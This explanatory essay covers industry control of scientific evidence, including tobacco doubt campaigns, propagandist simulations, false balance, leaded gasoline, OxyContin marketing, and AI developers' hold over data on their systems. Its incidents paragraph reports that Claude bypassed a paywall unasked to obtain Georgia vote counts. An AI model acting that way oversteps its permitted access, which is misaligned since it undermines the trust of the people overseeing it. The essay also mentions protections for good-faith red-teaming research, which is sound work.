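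The ban denies cigarette companies the use of a respected journal's name, which is understandable given how they used the prestige of the scientists they funded. But critics could find and explain the flaw in the 2003 study because the study was in print. A ban also doesn't change who sets the question or holds the data, and a company can still publish elsewhere. If non-publication causes most of the funding effect, as Oostrom's figures suggest for psychiatric drugs, refusing company papers could make the effect worse by giving companies another reason to withhold unwelcome results.

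## How a selection of true results can mislead

A company can withhold its own unwelcome studies but not those of independent scientists. It can still choose which independent studies to talk about. In 1954 the tobacco companies' research committee sent its pamphlet "A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy" to almost 200,000 people, including doctors, reporters and policy makers. The pamphlet emphasised findings that suited the industry and questioned the others.

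Selective sharing means publicising only the independent results that favour one side. Biased production means running one's own studies honestly but publishing only the favourable ones. Neither practice requires falsifying anything. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled how badly these practices can mislead an audience that reasons correctly from every result it hears.

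### Scientists, policy makers and a propagandist

The model is a computer simulation in which a group of scientists chooses between two actions, such as two treatments for a disease. Action A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Action B is new and has a success rate of 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. The scientists know only that B's success rate is either ε higher or ε lower than A's.

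Each scientist starts with a random credence, the probability they assign to B being better. In every round, scientists with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, n. The others use A, which gives them no evidence about B. The scientists share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone updates their credence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The simulation stops when all the scientists are at least 99 percent sure of B or all are using A.

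Policy makers run no trials. They listen to some or all of the scientists, and they begin as sceptics, with credences below 0.5. The propagandist sees every result but shares only those that favour A, sending them to every policy maker. The propagandist has no contact with the scientists and so does not influence their research.

### How a good treatment comes to look bad

Suppose that B succeeds 55 percent of the time and each study has 10 trials. The probability that an honest study shows fewer than five successes is

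Σ (i = 0 to 4) 10! ÷ (i! × (10 − i)!) × 0.55^i × 0.45^(10 − i) ≈ 0.26.

So the better treatment looks worse in about 26 percent of the studies, by chance alone. With 1,000 trials per study, fewer than 0.1 percent of studies would show it with a success rate below half.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. A success has a probability of 0.55 if B is the better action and 0.45 if it is the worse one, so each success multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Each failure divides them by the same number. Successes and failures cancel, which leaves

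new odds = old odds × (0.55/0.45)^(successes − failures).

Imagine a round in which ten scientists all test B and get 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 successes. Together they have 55 successes in 100 trials, which matches the true rate. A scientist who sees all the results sees ten more successes than failures and multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

A policy maker hears directly from two of the scientists, the ones with 5 and 6 successes out of 10, which gives a surplus of two successes. The propagandist then sends her the studies with 3, 4 and 4. Between them they contain 11 successes and 19 failures. Her total is now six more failures than successes, so she multiplies her odds by about 0.3. If every round turned out like this one, their beliefs in B would develop as follows:

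| | Scientist who sees all results | Policy maker, no propagandist | Policy maker, with propagandist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| After round 1 | 92% | 33% | 9% |
| After round 2 | 99% | 43% | 3% |
| After round 3 | 99.8% | 53% | 1% |

Every number the policy maker received was real, and she applied the formula correctly. She is nearly certain of something false because the sample she saw was unlike the research as a whole.

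These invented results are tidier than those of a real simulation run, but Weatherall and colleagues found the same divergence across a wide range of settings, averaging 1,000 runs for each. They excluded runs in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer. Without a propagandist, policy makers ended up with accurate beliefs, slightly behind the scientists.

### The tug of war

Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war between science and industry over the policy maker's belief. If B(t) is her credence in round t, then on average

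B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t),

where Y_S, the effect of the scientists, is always greater than 1, and Y_P, the effect of the propagandist, is always less than 1. If their product is below 1, the propagandist is winning.

Counting successes and failures shows who wins in the 55 percent example. An average 10-trial study contains one more success than failure. The studies that favour A contain about three more failures than successes, and they make up 26 percent of the total. Each scientist who tests B therefore supplies the propagandist with an average surplus of about 0.79 failures per round. If the policy maker hears from k scientists out of a field of K, her evidence changes each round by

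k − 0.79 × K.

In a field of 20 scientists, a policy maker has to listen to at least 16 before her beliefs start moving towards the truth. This explains why policy makers in the simulations did better when they heard from more scientists.

The same arithmetic explains how more research can mislead a policy maker who has time to listen to only ten scientists. In a field of ten, the balance is 10 − 7.9, and she slowly learns that B is better. In a field of twenty, it is 10 − 15.8, which counts against B. The ten additional scientists are as honest and competent as the rest, but she knows their work only through the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues found that larger fields often made policy makers' beliefs worse in this way, though not always, because the size of a field also affects how fast its members agree.

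Larger effects protect her. If B succeeded 70 percent of the time, only about 5 percent of 10-trial studies would show fewer than five successes, and the propagandist would have little to send. Smoking multiplied the rate of lung cancer many times over, so in this respect cigarettes were a harder case for a propagandist than most medical questions. Because human bodies vary a great deal, studies of modest effects will usually produce some results that point the wrong way.

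Earlier work with this kind of model, by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, had suggested that scientists can benefit from communicating slowly, because a few early flukes are then less likely to lead everyone to accept the wrong theory. Whether the longer debate also helps the public depends on whether the scientists or the propagandist is persuading it. In simulations with a 70 percent success rate and 20 trials per study, a slower network of scientists gave policy makers more time to learn the truth. With a 55 percent rate and 5 trials, it gave the propagandist more time to find misleading results, and policy makers did better when the scientists agreed quickly.

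### Many small studies or a few large ones

In biased production, the propagandist pays for new trials of B, using the same methods as everyone else, but publishes only the studies that favour A. If B succeeds 55 percent of the time, how should the propagandist divide a budget of 1,000 trials among studies?

| Trials per study | Number of studies | Share of studies that favour A | Average surplus of failures in those studies |
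|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 79 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.07% | almost none |

In every row, the full set of results contains about 550 successes and 450 failures. With one trial per study, the propagandist can publish all the failures and none of the successes, so that B seems never to work. One study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B, leaving nothing to publish. In the simulations too, the propagandist did best by running the smallest studies possible. In practice, no journal would print 450 reports of one failure each, and a regulator would ignore them, so the propagandist would do best with the smallest studies that readers still take seriously.

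The table also applies to selective sharing, where independent scientists divide the data into studies. A hundred small studies are as informative as one large one if somebody combines them all, but they make it much easier to pick out misleading results. Weatherall and colleagues therefore want funders to pay for a few large studies, or scientists to combine their small ones before publishing. They also point out that universities reward scientists for publishing often, which encourages small studies.

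Adding independent scientists always helped policy makers when the propagandist used biased production, because it was no longer using those scientists' results. Biased production is expensive, and readers may dismiss a study once they learn who paid for it. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy for a company when the field is large and the question is hard. A company could use both strategies, or could fund scientists whose methods already suit it and then publicise their findings.

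### The journalist who reports both sides

From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present controversial issues in a balanced way. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used it to insist on airtime for research favourable to cigarettes. To study the doctrine's effects, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who has no stake in the answer. Each round, the journalist gives policy makers, who have no other source, one randomly chosen result that favours B and one that favours A. If there is no new result for one side, the journalist repeats the last one for that side.

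Balanced reporting never made policy makers' beliefs more accurate than a journalist who reported two results at random or reported everything, and it often made them much less accurate at the point when the scientists agreed. Policy makers still learned the truth eventually. In the 55 percent example, an average 10-trial study that favours B has about 3.6 more successes than failures, while one that favours A has about 3.0 more failures than successes. A balanced pair of studies therefore adds a net half a success or so, compared with an average of two for a random pair, so the audience learns about a quarter as fast.

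A follow-up paper, *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023), examines reports of quantities that vary, such as the severity of hurricane seasons. Balance in this case means giving equal space to events above and below what people consider normal. Suppose climate change has made the average season more severe than people's idea of normal by one standard deviation (a measure of how much seasons usually vary). Readers who see reports of equal numbers of mild and severe seasons will put the average at only about 0.4 standard deviations above that normal. Balanced reporting therefore helps an outdated idea of normal persist, because that idea determines what counts as balanced.

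Mohseni and colleagues also found a case in which balance helps. If journalists report every season as twice as far from normal as it was, readers will put the average at 2 instead of 1. Balanced reporting of the same exaggerated figures lowers their estimate to about 0.8. This is closer to the truth, but readers will then think that seasons vary far more than they do. The estimate improves because one error partly cancels another, and it would be better not to exaggerate. Balance could also split readers into opposing camps when they tended to ignore reports that conflicted with what they already believed.

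Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, reached a similar conclusion about balance with a different design. They gave simulated scientists the real global temperature record from 1950 to 2017, and had everyone begin with only a 1 percent belief in climate change. A minority of contrarians looked only at three-year trends and also interpreted them with a bias against warming. (Looking at short trends was not enough to keep them sceptical. Without the bias, they too became convinced.)

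Unlike the tobacco model, this one let the contrarians talk to the scientists. The contrarians could delay the scientific consensus but never prevent it. The public also came to accept climate change, even when a fifth of the voices it heard were contrarian, as long as contrarians got no more attention than their numbers warranted. It stayed unconvinced when they got much more, especially when they sent as many messages as the mainstream scientists. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated public took far longer to accept climate change than Americans actually did.

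### Would a rational audience fall for it?

Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy makers as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. One can object that the source of a report is also evidence. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on selective reporting, uses the example of a coin that lands on one unknown side two-thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, the report favors a heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If the speaker reports only the heads, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the same report favors a tails-biased coin by 16 to 1.

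The policy maker in the earlier example could reason in the same way. She received three studies in which B did badly. If she knew that ten scientists were testing B and that the propagandist passes on every result with fewer than five successes, she could infer that the other seven studies each had five or more. Each study is about 1.5 times as likely to have such a result if B is the better action. Taking the three reported and seven unreported studies together, she should multiply her odds for B by about 3.3, although the propagandist meant to lower them. Selective sharing works in the model because she takes each report at face value.

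In practice, policy makers often have to take the evidence they are shown at face value. Correcting for selection requires knowing how many studies exist and how the speaker picked them, and few people outside a field know either. In *Manufacturing Doubt*, Bramoullé and Orset (2015) use an economic model that assumes citizens treat industry evidence as if it were independent science. They suggest people might do this because companies conceal their involvement and because people may assume that the news gives an accurate picture of the research. But discounting evidence can also cause problems. In other simulations, O'Connor and Weatherall found that some sensible-looking rules for distrusting unreliable sources can split a community into permanent factions.

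In Bramoullé and Orset's model, a company decides how much to spend on reassuring the public. Suppose each industry report halves the public's odds that a product is harmful, and the company wants to hold public belief in the harm at 20 percent. It needs two reports when scientists are 50 percent sure of the harm, four at 80 percent, and six at 94 percent. Spending rises as the evidence of harm gets stronger, until the reports cost more than they are worth to the company and it abruptly stops. The cigarette companies don't fit this prediction well, since they were still calling lung cancer a mystery in 1982, eighteen years after the Surgeon General's report, unless their profits made even very expensive reassurance worth buying.

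Double counting is a smaller problem with the tobacco model. A policy maker may hear about an unfavourable study from both the scientist who ran it and the propagandist, and she counts it twice. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed double counting, the results were similar but the propagandist was weaker, particularly against policy makers who heard from many scientists. In the field of 20 scientists, a policy maker then needs to hear from only 9, instead of 16, to move towards the truth.

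Weatherall and colleagues say that a simulation like this gives "how-potentially" information, meaning that the process is realistic enough that it could occur. They think that the model and the historical record together give strong reasons to believe that the strategy delayed action on smoking, but they accept that modelling alone cannot prove it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), a survey of such simulations, reports that critics want abstract models checked against empirical data before anyone uses them to explain real events. There is evidence that people share studies selectively. Tech Policy Press' *Addressing the dangers of misrepresenting scientific evidence online* describes an analysis of 5 million tweets about masks, in which both science journalists and conspiracy theorists amplified some studies and disparaged others.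 The analysis concerns what people posted, and readers may not have believed it.

The survey also recommends studying a question with several different models, to see whether a result depends on one set of assumptions. The harm done by false balance holds up fairly well on this test, since it appears in models of treatments, hurricanes and global temperature. But the audience in all of these models takes what it hears more or less at face value, so they cannot show what a warier audience would do. In an earlier model by Holman and Bruner, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors could learn whom to trust, and they eventually ignored the industry's agent. That agent was sharing its own slanted data, though, which would have looked odd next to everyone else's. A propagandist who passes on other people's studies is harder to catch, because each study comes from a scientist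 the doctors have good reason to trust.

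## How much of the delay did doubt cause?

Simulations suggest that a selection of true results could have slowed action on smoking, but they cannot show that it did, or by how many years. Anyone who blames a campaign of doubt for a delay is making three claims:

1. By a certain date, the evidence justified action.
2. Action came later than that.
3. Without the campaign, action would have come sooner.

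Historians can date the evidence and the action, though they may disagree about which study to count from. American cigarette packs carried warnings from 1966, nine years after Britain's Medical Research Council had judged that smoking causes lung cancer. But no record shows when the warnings would have come without the campaign. Doubt caused six years of delay if Congress would otherwise have required them by 1960, and none if Congress would have waited until 1966 anyway, however dishonest the campaign was.

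Many other obstacles also slowed action on smoking. Nearly half of American adults smoked, and many of them were addicted. Cigarettes brought in tax revenue and gave farmers and factory workers a living. The companies lobbied, and agencies often had little power over the product. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* adds that Presidents Franklin Roosevelt, Eisenhower and Johnson all smoked.

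The question of what percentage of the delay each cause explains may have no answer. Suppose a committee in Congress will block a bill if tobacco growers object or if voters think the science is unsettled. As long as the growers object, convincing voters that the science is settled changes nothing, so doubt seems to cause none of the delay. Now suppose the growers' allies dare to block the bill only while they can call the science unsettled. Convincing the voters would then end the delay, but so would buying off the growers, so doubt and lobbying each seem to cause all of it. A historian might not be able to tell from the committee's minutes which situation it was.

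### What Americans believed about smoking

If the cigarette companies' campaign worked on the public, the effect should show up in polls. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects surveys going back to the 1940s. By June 1954, 90 percent of Americans had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39 percent believed it was one of the causes. Another 28 percent did not believe it, and 28 percent had no opinion.

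Belief rose to 50 percent in the summer of 1957, after an American Cancer Society report, which three-quarters of the public had heard of. In seven more polls up to July 1963, it moved between 44 and 55 percent with no clear trend, although the evidence kept getting stronger. In March 1964, two months after the Surgeon General's report, it was 62 percent.

We would expect the stall if the companies were successfully keeping the question open, but it has other possible explanations. People may have been waiting for the government's verdict. Surgeon General Burney's 1959 statement had no visible effect on belief, which was 55 percent that June and 50 percent the next May. But his statement appeared in a medical journal, while the 1964 report came from a committee that had spent more than a year on the evidence, and it was front-page news.

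The polling company Gallup also asked people whether they had smoked a cigarette in the past week. Set beside the figures on belief, the answers are discouraging for anyone who thinks that doubt was the main obstacle:

| Year | Believed smoking was a cause of lung cancer | Had smoked in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 39% | 45% |
| 1957 | 47–50% | 42% |
| 1969 | 67% | 40% |
| 1972 | 71% | 43% |
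| 1977 | 81% | 38% |
| 1981 | 83% | 35% |

Between 1954 and 1972, belief in the link rose by 32 points, while smoking fell by two points. Blizzard points out in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* that the steady decline began only after 1972, shortly after cigarette advertising ended on radio and television. He thinks one could argue from Gallup's figures that restricting the companies and the places where people could smoke achieved more than educating smokers.

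A sceptic can make a strong case that the tobacco companies spent a great deal of money promoting doubt that made little difference to what people did. By the middle of 1954 nearly everyone had heard the warnings about smoking, and 70 percent of Americans already thought it was harmful. People went on smoking even after most Americans accepted the link with cancer. Nicotine is addictive, the harm is decades away, and most smokers expect to quit in time.

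The totals may not show the full effect, however. More women were taking up smoking in these years, so the overall rate could have stayed level while many men quit. Smokers could also agree that smoking is "one of the causes" of lung cancer without knowing how large the risk is. In a study that R. J. Reynolds sponsored in 1970, 68 percent of smokers either agreed that moderate smoking is safe or did not know. In 1977 the psychologist Martin Fishbein told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, that almost half of smokers had not fully accepted that smoking is dangerous.

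The companies had not helped these smokers. In the Frank Statement, they had promised research and cooperation with public health officials. In 1955 the tobacco committee's scientific director, Clarence Little, said on television that if anyone found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, "it would be made public immediately". By then Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the literature for the company and concluded that studies of patients tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1962 his colleague Alan Rodgman wrote that much of the company's data on smoke was still unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or material the company might patent.

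The companies broke their promises, and many of their customers were badly informed. The broken promises probably contributed to that ignorance, but no one compared smokers who had seen the Frank Statement with similar smokers who had not. The first poll on lung cancer also dates from the month the statement appeared, so there is no earlier figure to measure a change from.

### The slump of 1953 and 1954

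Cigarette sales give a slightly better test, because they responded quickly to the first cancer scare. Sales per person fell by 2.8 percent in 1953 and 6.1 percent in 1954, then rebounded in 1955 and rose in nearly every one of the next dozen years. The companies published the Frank Statement in January 1954. Judging only by these dates, the companies seem to have reassured frightened smokers, who then went back to smoking.

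In *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (1985), Calfee, an economist at the FTC writing in a personal capacity, gives a very different explanation. He thinks the cigarette makers caused much of the slump themselves. The smaller firms advertised their brands as less dangerous than the others, and every such advertisement reminded smokers that there was something to fear. Kent promised "real health protection", and Philip Morris claimed to take "the Fear Out of Smoking".

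This looks self-destructive, but it could pay for a small firm. Suppose that an advertisement frightens 2 in every 100 smokers into quitting and raises the firm's share of the remaining market from 6 to 7 percent. The firm's customers go from 6 to

98 × 0.07 ≈ 6.9,

a gain of 14 percent, and its rivals bear the loss. The two biggest companies, which had 59 percent of the market and the most to lose, avoided such advertising. Brown and Williamson, one of the smallest and the most aggressive in selling filters, was the only major company whose sales grew in 1954.

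In September 1954 the FTC told cigarette manufacturers to stop making health claims they could not prove, and by the following year the frightening advertisements had gone. Calfee argues that the agency helped the industry by ending competition over whose cigarettes were least harmful, which the companies had found hard to end themselves.

The timing fits Calfee's account at least as well as the story about the Frank Statement. Sales fell more than twice as fast in the year after the statement as in the year before it. They recovered when the fear advertising stopped, but by then the news was also older, and all the major companies were selling filter cigarettes, which reassured smokers without disputing any evidence. The statement may have kept the slump from being worse or smokers' fears from lasting longer, but the sales figures can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

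Calfee also blames the FTC for a later delay. From 1957 to 1960 it tolerated advertising about tar and nicotine, and the average amount of both in cigarettes fell by more than a third. The agency then negotiated an end to such advertising, and progress slowed until it reversed this policy in 1966. This argument now looks weaker, because smokers of low-tar cigarettes puff harder and smoke more of them, which cancels most of the benefit. Even so, a regulator can slow progress with a rule it believes in.

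The slump does count against the sceptic in one respect, because smokers cut back sharply when they were frightened. Calfee also cites a 1977 analysis by Warner, which found that the health news of the early 1950s had a lasting effect on smoking. Information could therefore change behaviour, at least when it was alarming and repeated, so a company had reason to want it to sound less alarming.

### Canada and Britain

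The ideal comparison would be a country just like the United States whose cigarette companies had kept quiet. Canada is an imperfect substitute. Canadians accepted the link no sooner than Americans did, even though the Frank Statement ran in American newspapers. Duch and colleagues put Canadian belief at 38 percent in 1954 and 54 percent in 1963, practically the same as in the United States. By 1971 Canada was behind, at 58 percent against 71. Either the American campaign had little effect on belief, or it reached Canadians too, which is quite likely since they read and watched much of the same media.

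Britain is more informative about governments. British companies had their own committee and paid Ronald Fisher as a consultant, so there was plenty of doubt there too. But the British government publicly accepted the Medical Research Council's verdict in 1957, seven years before the American Surgeon General's report. If official doubt had been the main cause of delay, Britain should have acted well before the United States. It took cigarette advertisements off television in 1965, about five years earlier, but warnings appeared on British packs only in 1971, five years later than on American ones. The British government depended on tobacco taxes, which gave it a reason to move slowly even after it accepted the science.

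Institutions outside the tobacco industry had their own reasons to delay action. *Blowing Smoke*, a critical account of what followed the 1964 report, accuses government, universities, foundations and health organisations of preferring money for endless research to action against smoking. It traces this preference to the cigarette companies' 1954 strategy, though scientists would have sought grants without the companies' influence.

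The cigarette companies' campaign probably did delay action, most likely from 1957 to 1964, when the evidence was strong, belief in it had stopped growing and American officials had not yet committed themselves. The companies thought the campaign was working, since Fred Panzer's 1972 memo called it a success in court and in politics, but Panzer worked for the Tobacco Institute and was promoting a strategy. A delay of a few years seems plausible, and so does one of ten or more if doubt made politicians willing to do nothing. It's much less plausible that most smokers would have quit in the 1950s without the campaign.

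### Leaded gasoline and the catalytic converter

Countries stopped using leaded gasoline at very different times, and engine technology explains much of the pattern. A catalytic converter cleans exhaust with a thin layer of metals such as platinum. Lead coats the metals and ruins them, so a country that wants converters on its cars has to sell unleaded fuel. It can then withdraw leaded fuel as older cars wear out.

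American carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new cars from the 1975 model year, and the United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. Japan, which also adopted strict exhaust limits in the 1970s, had stopped using leaded gasoline by the late 1980s. In the European Union, converters became standard on new gasoline cars only around 1993, and most member states ended general sales of leaded fuel by 2000. The evidence about lead and children was available to all of these governments at the same time, so they would have acted closer together if that evidence had determined the timing.

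One episode allows a rough estimate of how much delay doubt caused late in the dispute over leaded gasoline. In January 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency required large filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline by July 1974, because lead ruined catalytic converters. This rule did not depend on proof that lead harmed children, and stations began selling unleaded fuel on schedule. In December 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in the rest of their gasoline to protect people's health. Ethyl's lawsuit over the health evidence held up that rule until 1976.

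That suggests a delay of two or three years in the 1970s. The decades before then are harder to judge. The lead industry had little contrary evidence to dispute before the 1960s, so the decision to let Ethyl pay for the research matters more here than anything Robert Kehoe said about the results. Publicly funded research might have brought action forward by ten or twenty years. It might also have made almost no difference, because officials had no law to use against the fuel and there was no strong federal agency until 1970.

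Leaded gasoline stayed on sale in some countries long after the scientific argument over it had ended. The countries of sub-Saharan Africa stopped selling it for cars by 2006, after a campaign led by the United Nations Environment Programme. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, a quarter of a century after the American ban. Sales continued mostly because old refineries were expensive to upgrade, and sometimes because of corruption. In 2010 Innospec, a maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts over bribes to officials in Iraq and Indonesia who were buying it.

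It is fairly certain that the industry's control of research delayed the discovery of harm, but much less certain how much this delayed the withdrawal of leaded gasoline. Catalytic converters would probably have ended the use of lead in American gasoline eventually even if no one had challenged Kehoe, but it would have taken longer because older cars would have kept burning fuel with as much lead as before.

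### OxyContin and the triplicate states

The best measurement of any of these effects comes from opioids, and it depends on an old prescribing rule. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe the strongest legal opioids on a triplicate form. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for suspicious prescribing. Doctors disliked the forms because they were a nuisance and could lead the government to question their decisions.

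Before Purdue launched OxyContin, researchers it hired reported from focus groups that doctors in triplicate states were unenthusiastic about the drug. They advised that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states".

Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, used this as a natural experiment. They compared how overdose deaths changed after 1996 in the two groups of states, a method called difference-in-differences:

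effect = change in states without the forms − change in states with the forms.

Comparing changes accounts for the groups' different starting levels. The triplicate states had more overdose deaths before 1996, partly because of cocaine. The method relies on the assumption that the groups would have followed parallel trends if OxyContin had affected them equally. Their trends were similar in the years before the launch.

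They soon separated. By 2000, states without the forms were receiving over 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person. The extra deaths grew for two decades:

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in states without the forms | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Alpert and colleagues estimate that the states without the forms would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths over the whole period, and 45 percent fewer deaths from opioids, if they had required the forms at the launch. These states had about 200 million people, so the estimate implies very roughly 185,000 fewer deaths.

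The study tests many other features of the five states that could explain the gap. Hydrocodone, another common opioid, mostly fell outside the triplicate rules, and people in both groups of states received almost identical amounts of it. The gap remained when the study compared the four biggest triplicate states with the four biggest other states, and when it accounted for region. No other set of five states had such low growth in overdose deaths in all three periods.

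Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing made most of the difference, although the forms might also have protected people by making doctors cautious. Indiana and Michigan help to separate the two explanations, because both had required triplicate forms but dropped them in 1994. If a cautious medical culture had been the cause, it should have lingered in those two states and kept deaths low. Instead, deaths there rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never had the forms. The five triplicate states all dropped their forms by 2004, and their death rates stayed low. Purdue directed its salespeople to doctors who already prescribed a lot, so states it had neglected at the start continued to get less attention.

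This is good evidence, but two states is a small sample, and Alpert and colleagues have no figures on how much Purdue spent in each state during the launch. The earliest figures they could use cover payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016, when states without the forms received 44 to 71 percent more per person than states with them.

The figures for later years also include deaths from heroin and fentanyl. Alpert and colleagues count these as a consequence of OxyContin, because many users switched to heroin after Purdue made the tablets harder to crush in 2010. That is reasonable, but fentanyl also spread through the eastern states earlier than the western ones because of differences in the local heroin supply. This may partly explain why California and Texas had lower death rates in those years. It can't explain the gap before 2010, which was almost entirely in deaths from the group of drugs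 that includes OxyContin.

Their boldest estimate is that OxyContin explains 79 percent of the rise in the national overdose death rate since 1996. They had to estimate what would have happened with no OxyContin at all, a situation no state was ever in. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, a critique in an economics journal, goes further and calls the evidence "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role. It accepts that the drug and its marketing caused some of the deaths, but only as part of a broad rise in all prescription opioids from 1991 to 2012. That rise did happen, but it doesn't by itself explain why the five triplicate states escaped so much of it. The 34 percent estimate deserves considerably more trust than the 79 percent one.

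The study measures marketing and access together, so neither figure isolates the effect of telling doctors that fewer than one percent of patients become addicted. Doctors in a state that Purdue's salespeople neglected missed that claim, but they also missed the free dinners, the talk of fewer peaks and valleys, and the repeated visits that keep a drug in a doctor's mind. They also prescribed less OxyContin to begin with, so fewer tablets were available to misuse. Isolating the claim's effect would require a comparison with doctors who got the same visits without hearing it, and Purdue had no reason to run that experiment.

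The study also counts deaths rather than years of delay. It is strong evidence that the launch of OxyContin killed a great many people, but it doesn't show how much sooner the Food and Drug Administration would have changed the label if Purdue had been candid.

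## What AI developers control about the evidence on their systems

Clair Patterson could measure the lead in Greenland ice without Ethyl's permission. Much of the evidence about the newest AI systems is harder to get because the systems run on their developers' computers and the records stay there. Control of evidence is the power to decide who may study a product, what data they may use, and what they may publish. AI developers have a lot of this power, although outsiders can learn quite a bit without asking them.

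| Evidence | What the developer alone holds | What outsiders can do without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Unreleased models, including ones its staff already use | Test released models, and take apart those with open weights |
| Training | The data, the methods and the computing power spent | Probe a released model for text it has memorised |
| Usage | Logs of conversations and of what AI agents did | Survey users, or run experiments with volunteers |
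| Incidents | Internal records of models misbehaving | Collect cases that users or victims report |
| Studies | Results the company has not published | Run similar studies at their own expense |

A model has open weights if its developer has published the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run it, alter it and look inside it, and the developer can't take it back. Outsiders can only send questions to a closed model, through an account the developer may suspend. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that the risk of suspension discourages honest researchers, because looking for dangerous behaviour can resemble misuse and break the terms of service. They asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith.

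The effects of AI on people are often easier to study than the models. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers, who did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. They took 19 percent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. No AI company had to agree to this. (The tools have improved enormously since, so the result says little about today's.)

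In 2025 OpenAI's economists and their academic colleagues published a study of usage logs from about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, which nobody could have done without the company. Privacy is a good reason not to give such conversations to anyone who asks, but withholding them also lets OpenAI decide which questions people can use them to answer.

Incident records are perhaps the most awkward case. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) appears on a site that also covers AI incidents. In one, Anthropic confirmed that its model Claude had bypassed a paywall without being asked, to get vote counts from Georgia during an internal statistics project. Anthropic said Claude had not touched any individual voter's records. Outsiders can discuss the incidents companies confirm, but they can't calculate how often incidents happen because they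 don't know how many others there were or how many tasks went normally.

### Social media as a precedent

Social media companies had this kind of control before AI developers did, and researchers have had longer to see its effects. That precedent is not evidence about how any AI company behaves.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2025) points out that technology companies generate and hold the data scientists need to study their products, and also fund much of the research. An oil company may fund climate science, but it does not own the instruments that measure temperature. A platform can give data to one team and refuse another, help researchers whose questions it likes, and hire people who would otherwise study it from outside. It can also change the product while a study is running.

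During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on several large experiments. One compared Facebook's usual feed with a simple chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that Meta had made emergency changes to the usual feed during the experiment, and that these changes reduced the misinformation users saw by roughly a quarter. So the experiment compared the chronological feed with one that showed less misinformation than usual. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy. But he described its independence as "independence by permission" and did not recommend the project as a model for others.

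*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., January 2026) found that about half of the social media studies in leading journals came from authors with ties to the industry, such as past funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those ties were undisclosed. Reviewers and editors often had undisclosed ties too. Studies with industry ties also tended to focus on topics other than the effects of platform-wide features. Industry influence could explain this, or researchers who study individual users may simply have more reason to work with a company in the first place.

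The most damaging allegation, made by school districts suing Meta, concerns the company's own study. Reuters covered their court filing in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen had people stop using Facebook for a week, and the participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filing, Meta then ended the project and attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company, although some of its own researchers thought the finding was valid. Meta replied that it stopped because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs were quoting selectively.

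Meta's objection has some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if they have read that it makes people miserable, they may report feeling better for that reason alone. But this is true of any such experiment, and the usual response is to design a better one. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020), working outside Meta, paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and found a small improvement in well-being. They didn't need Meta's data for this, but they would have needed it to find out which features of Facebook were responsible.

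### Disputes among OpenAI's researchers

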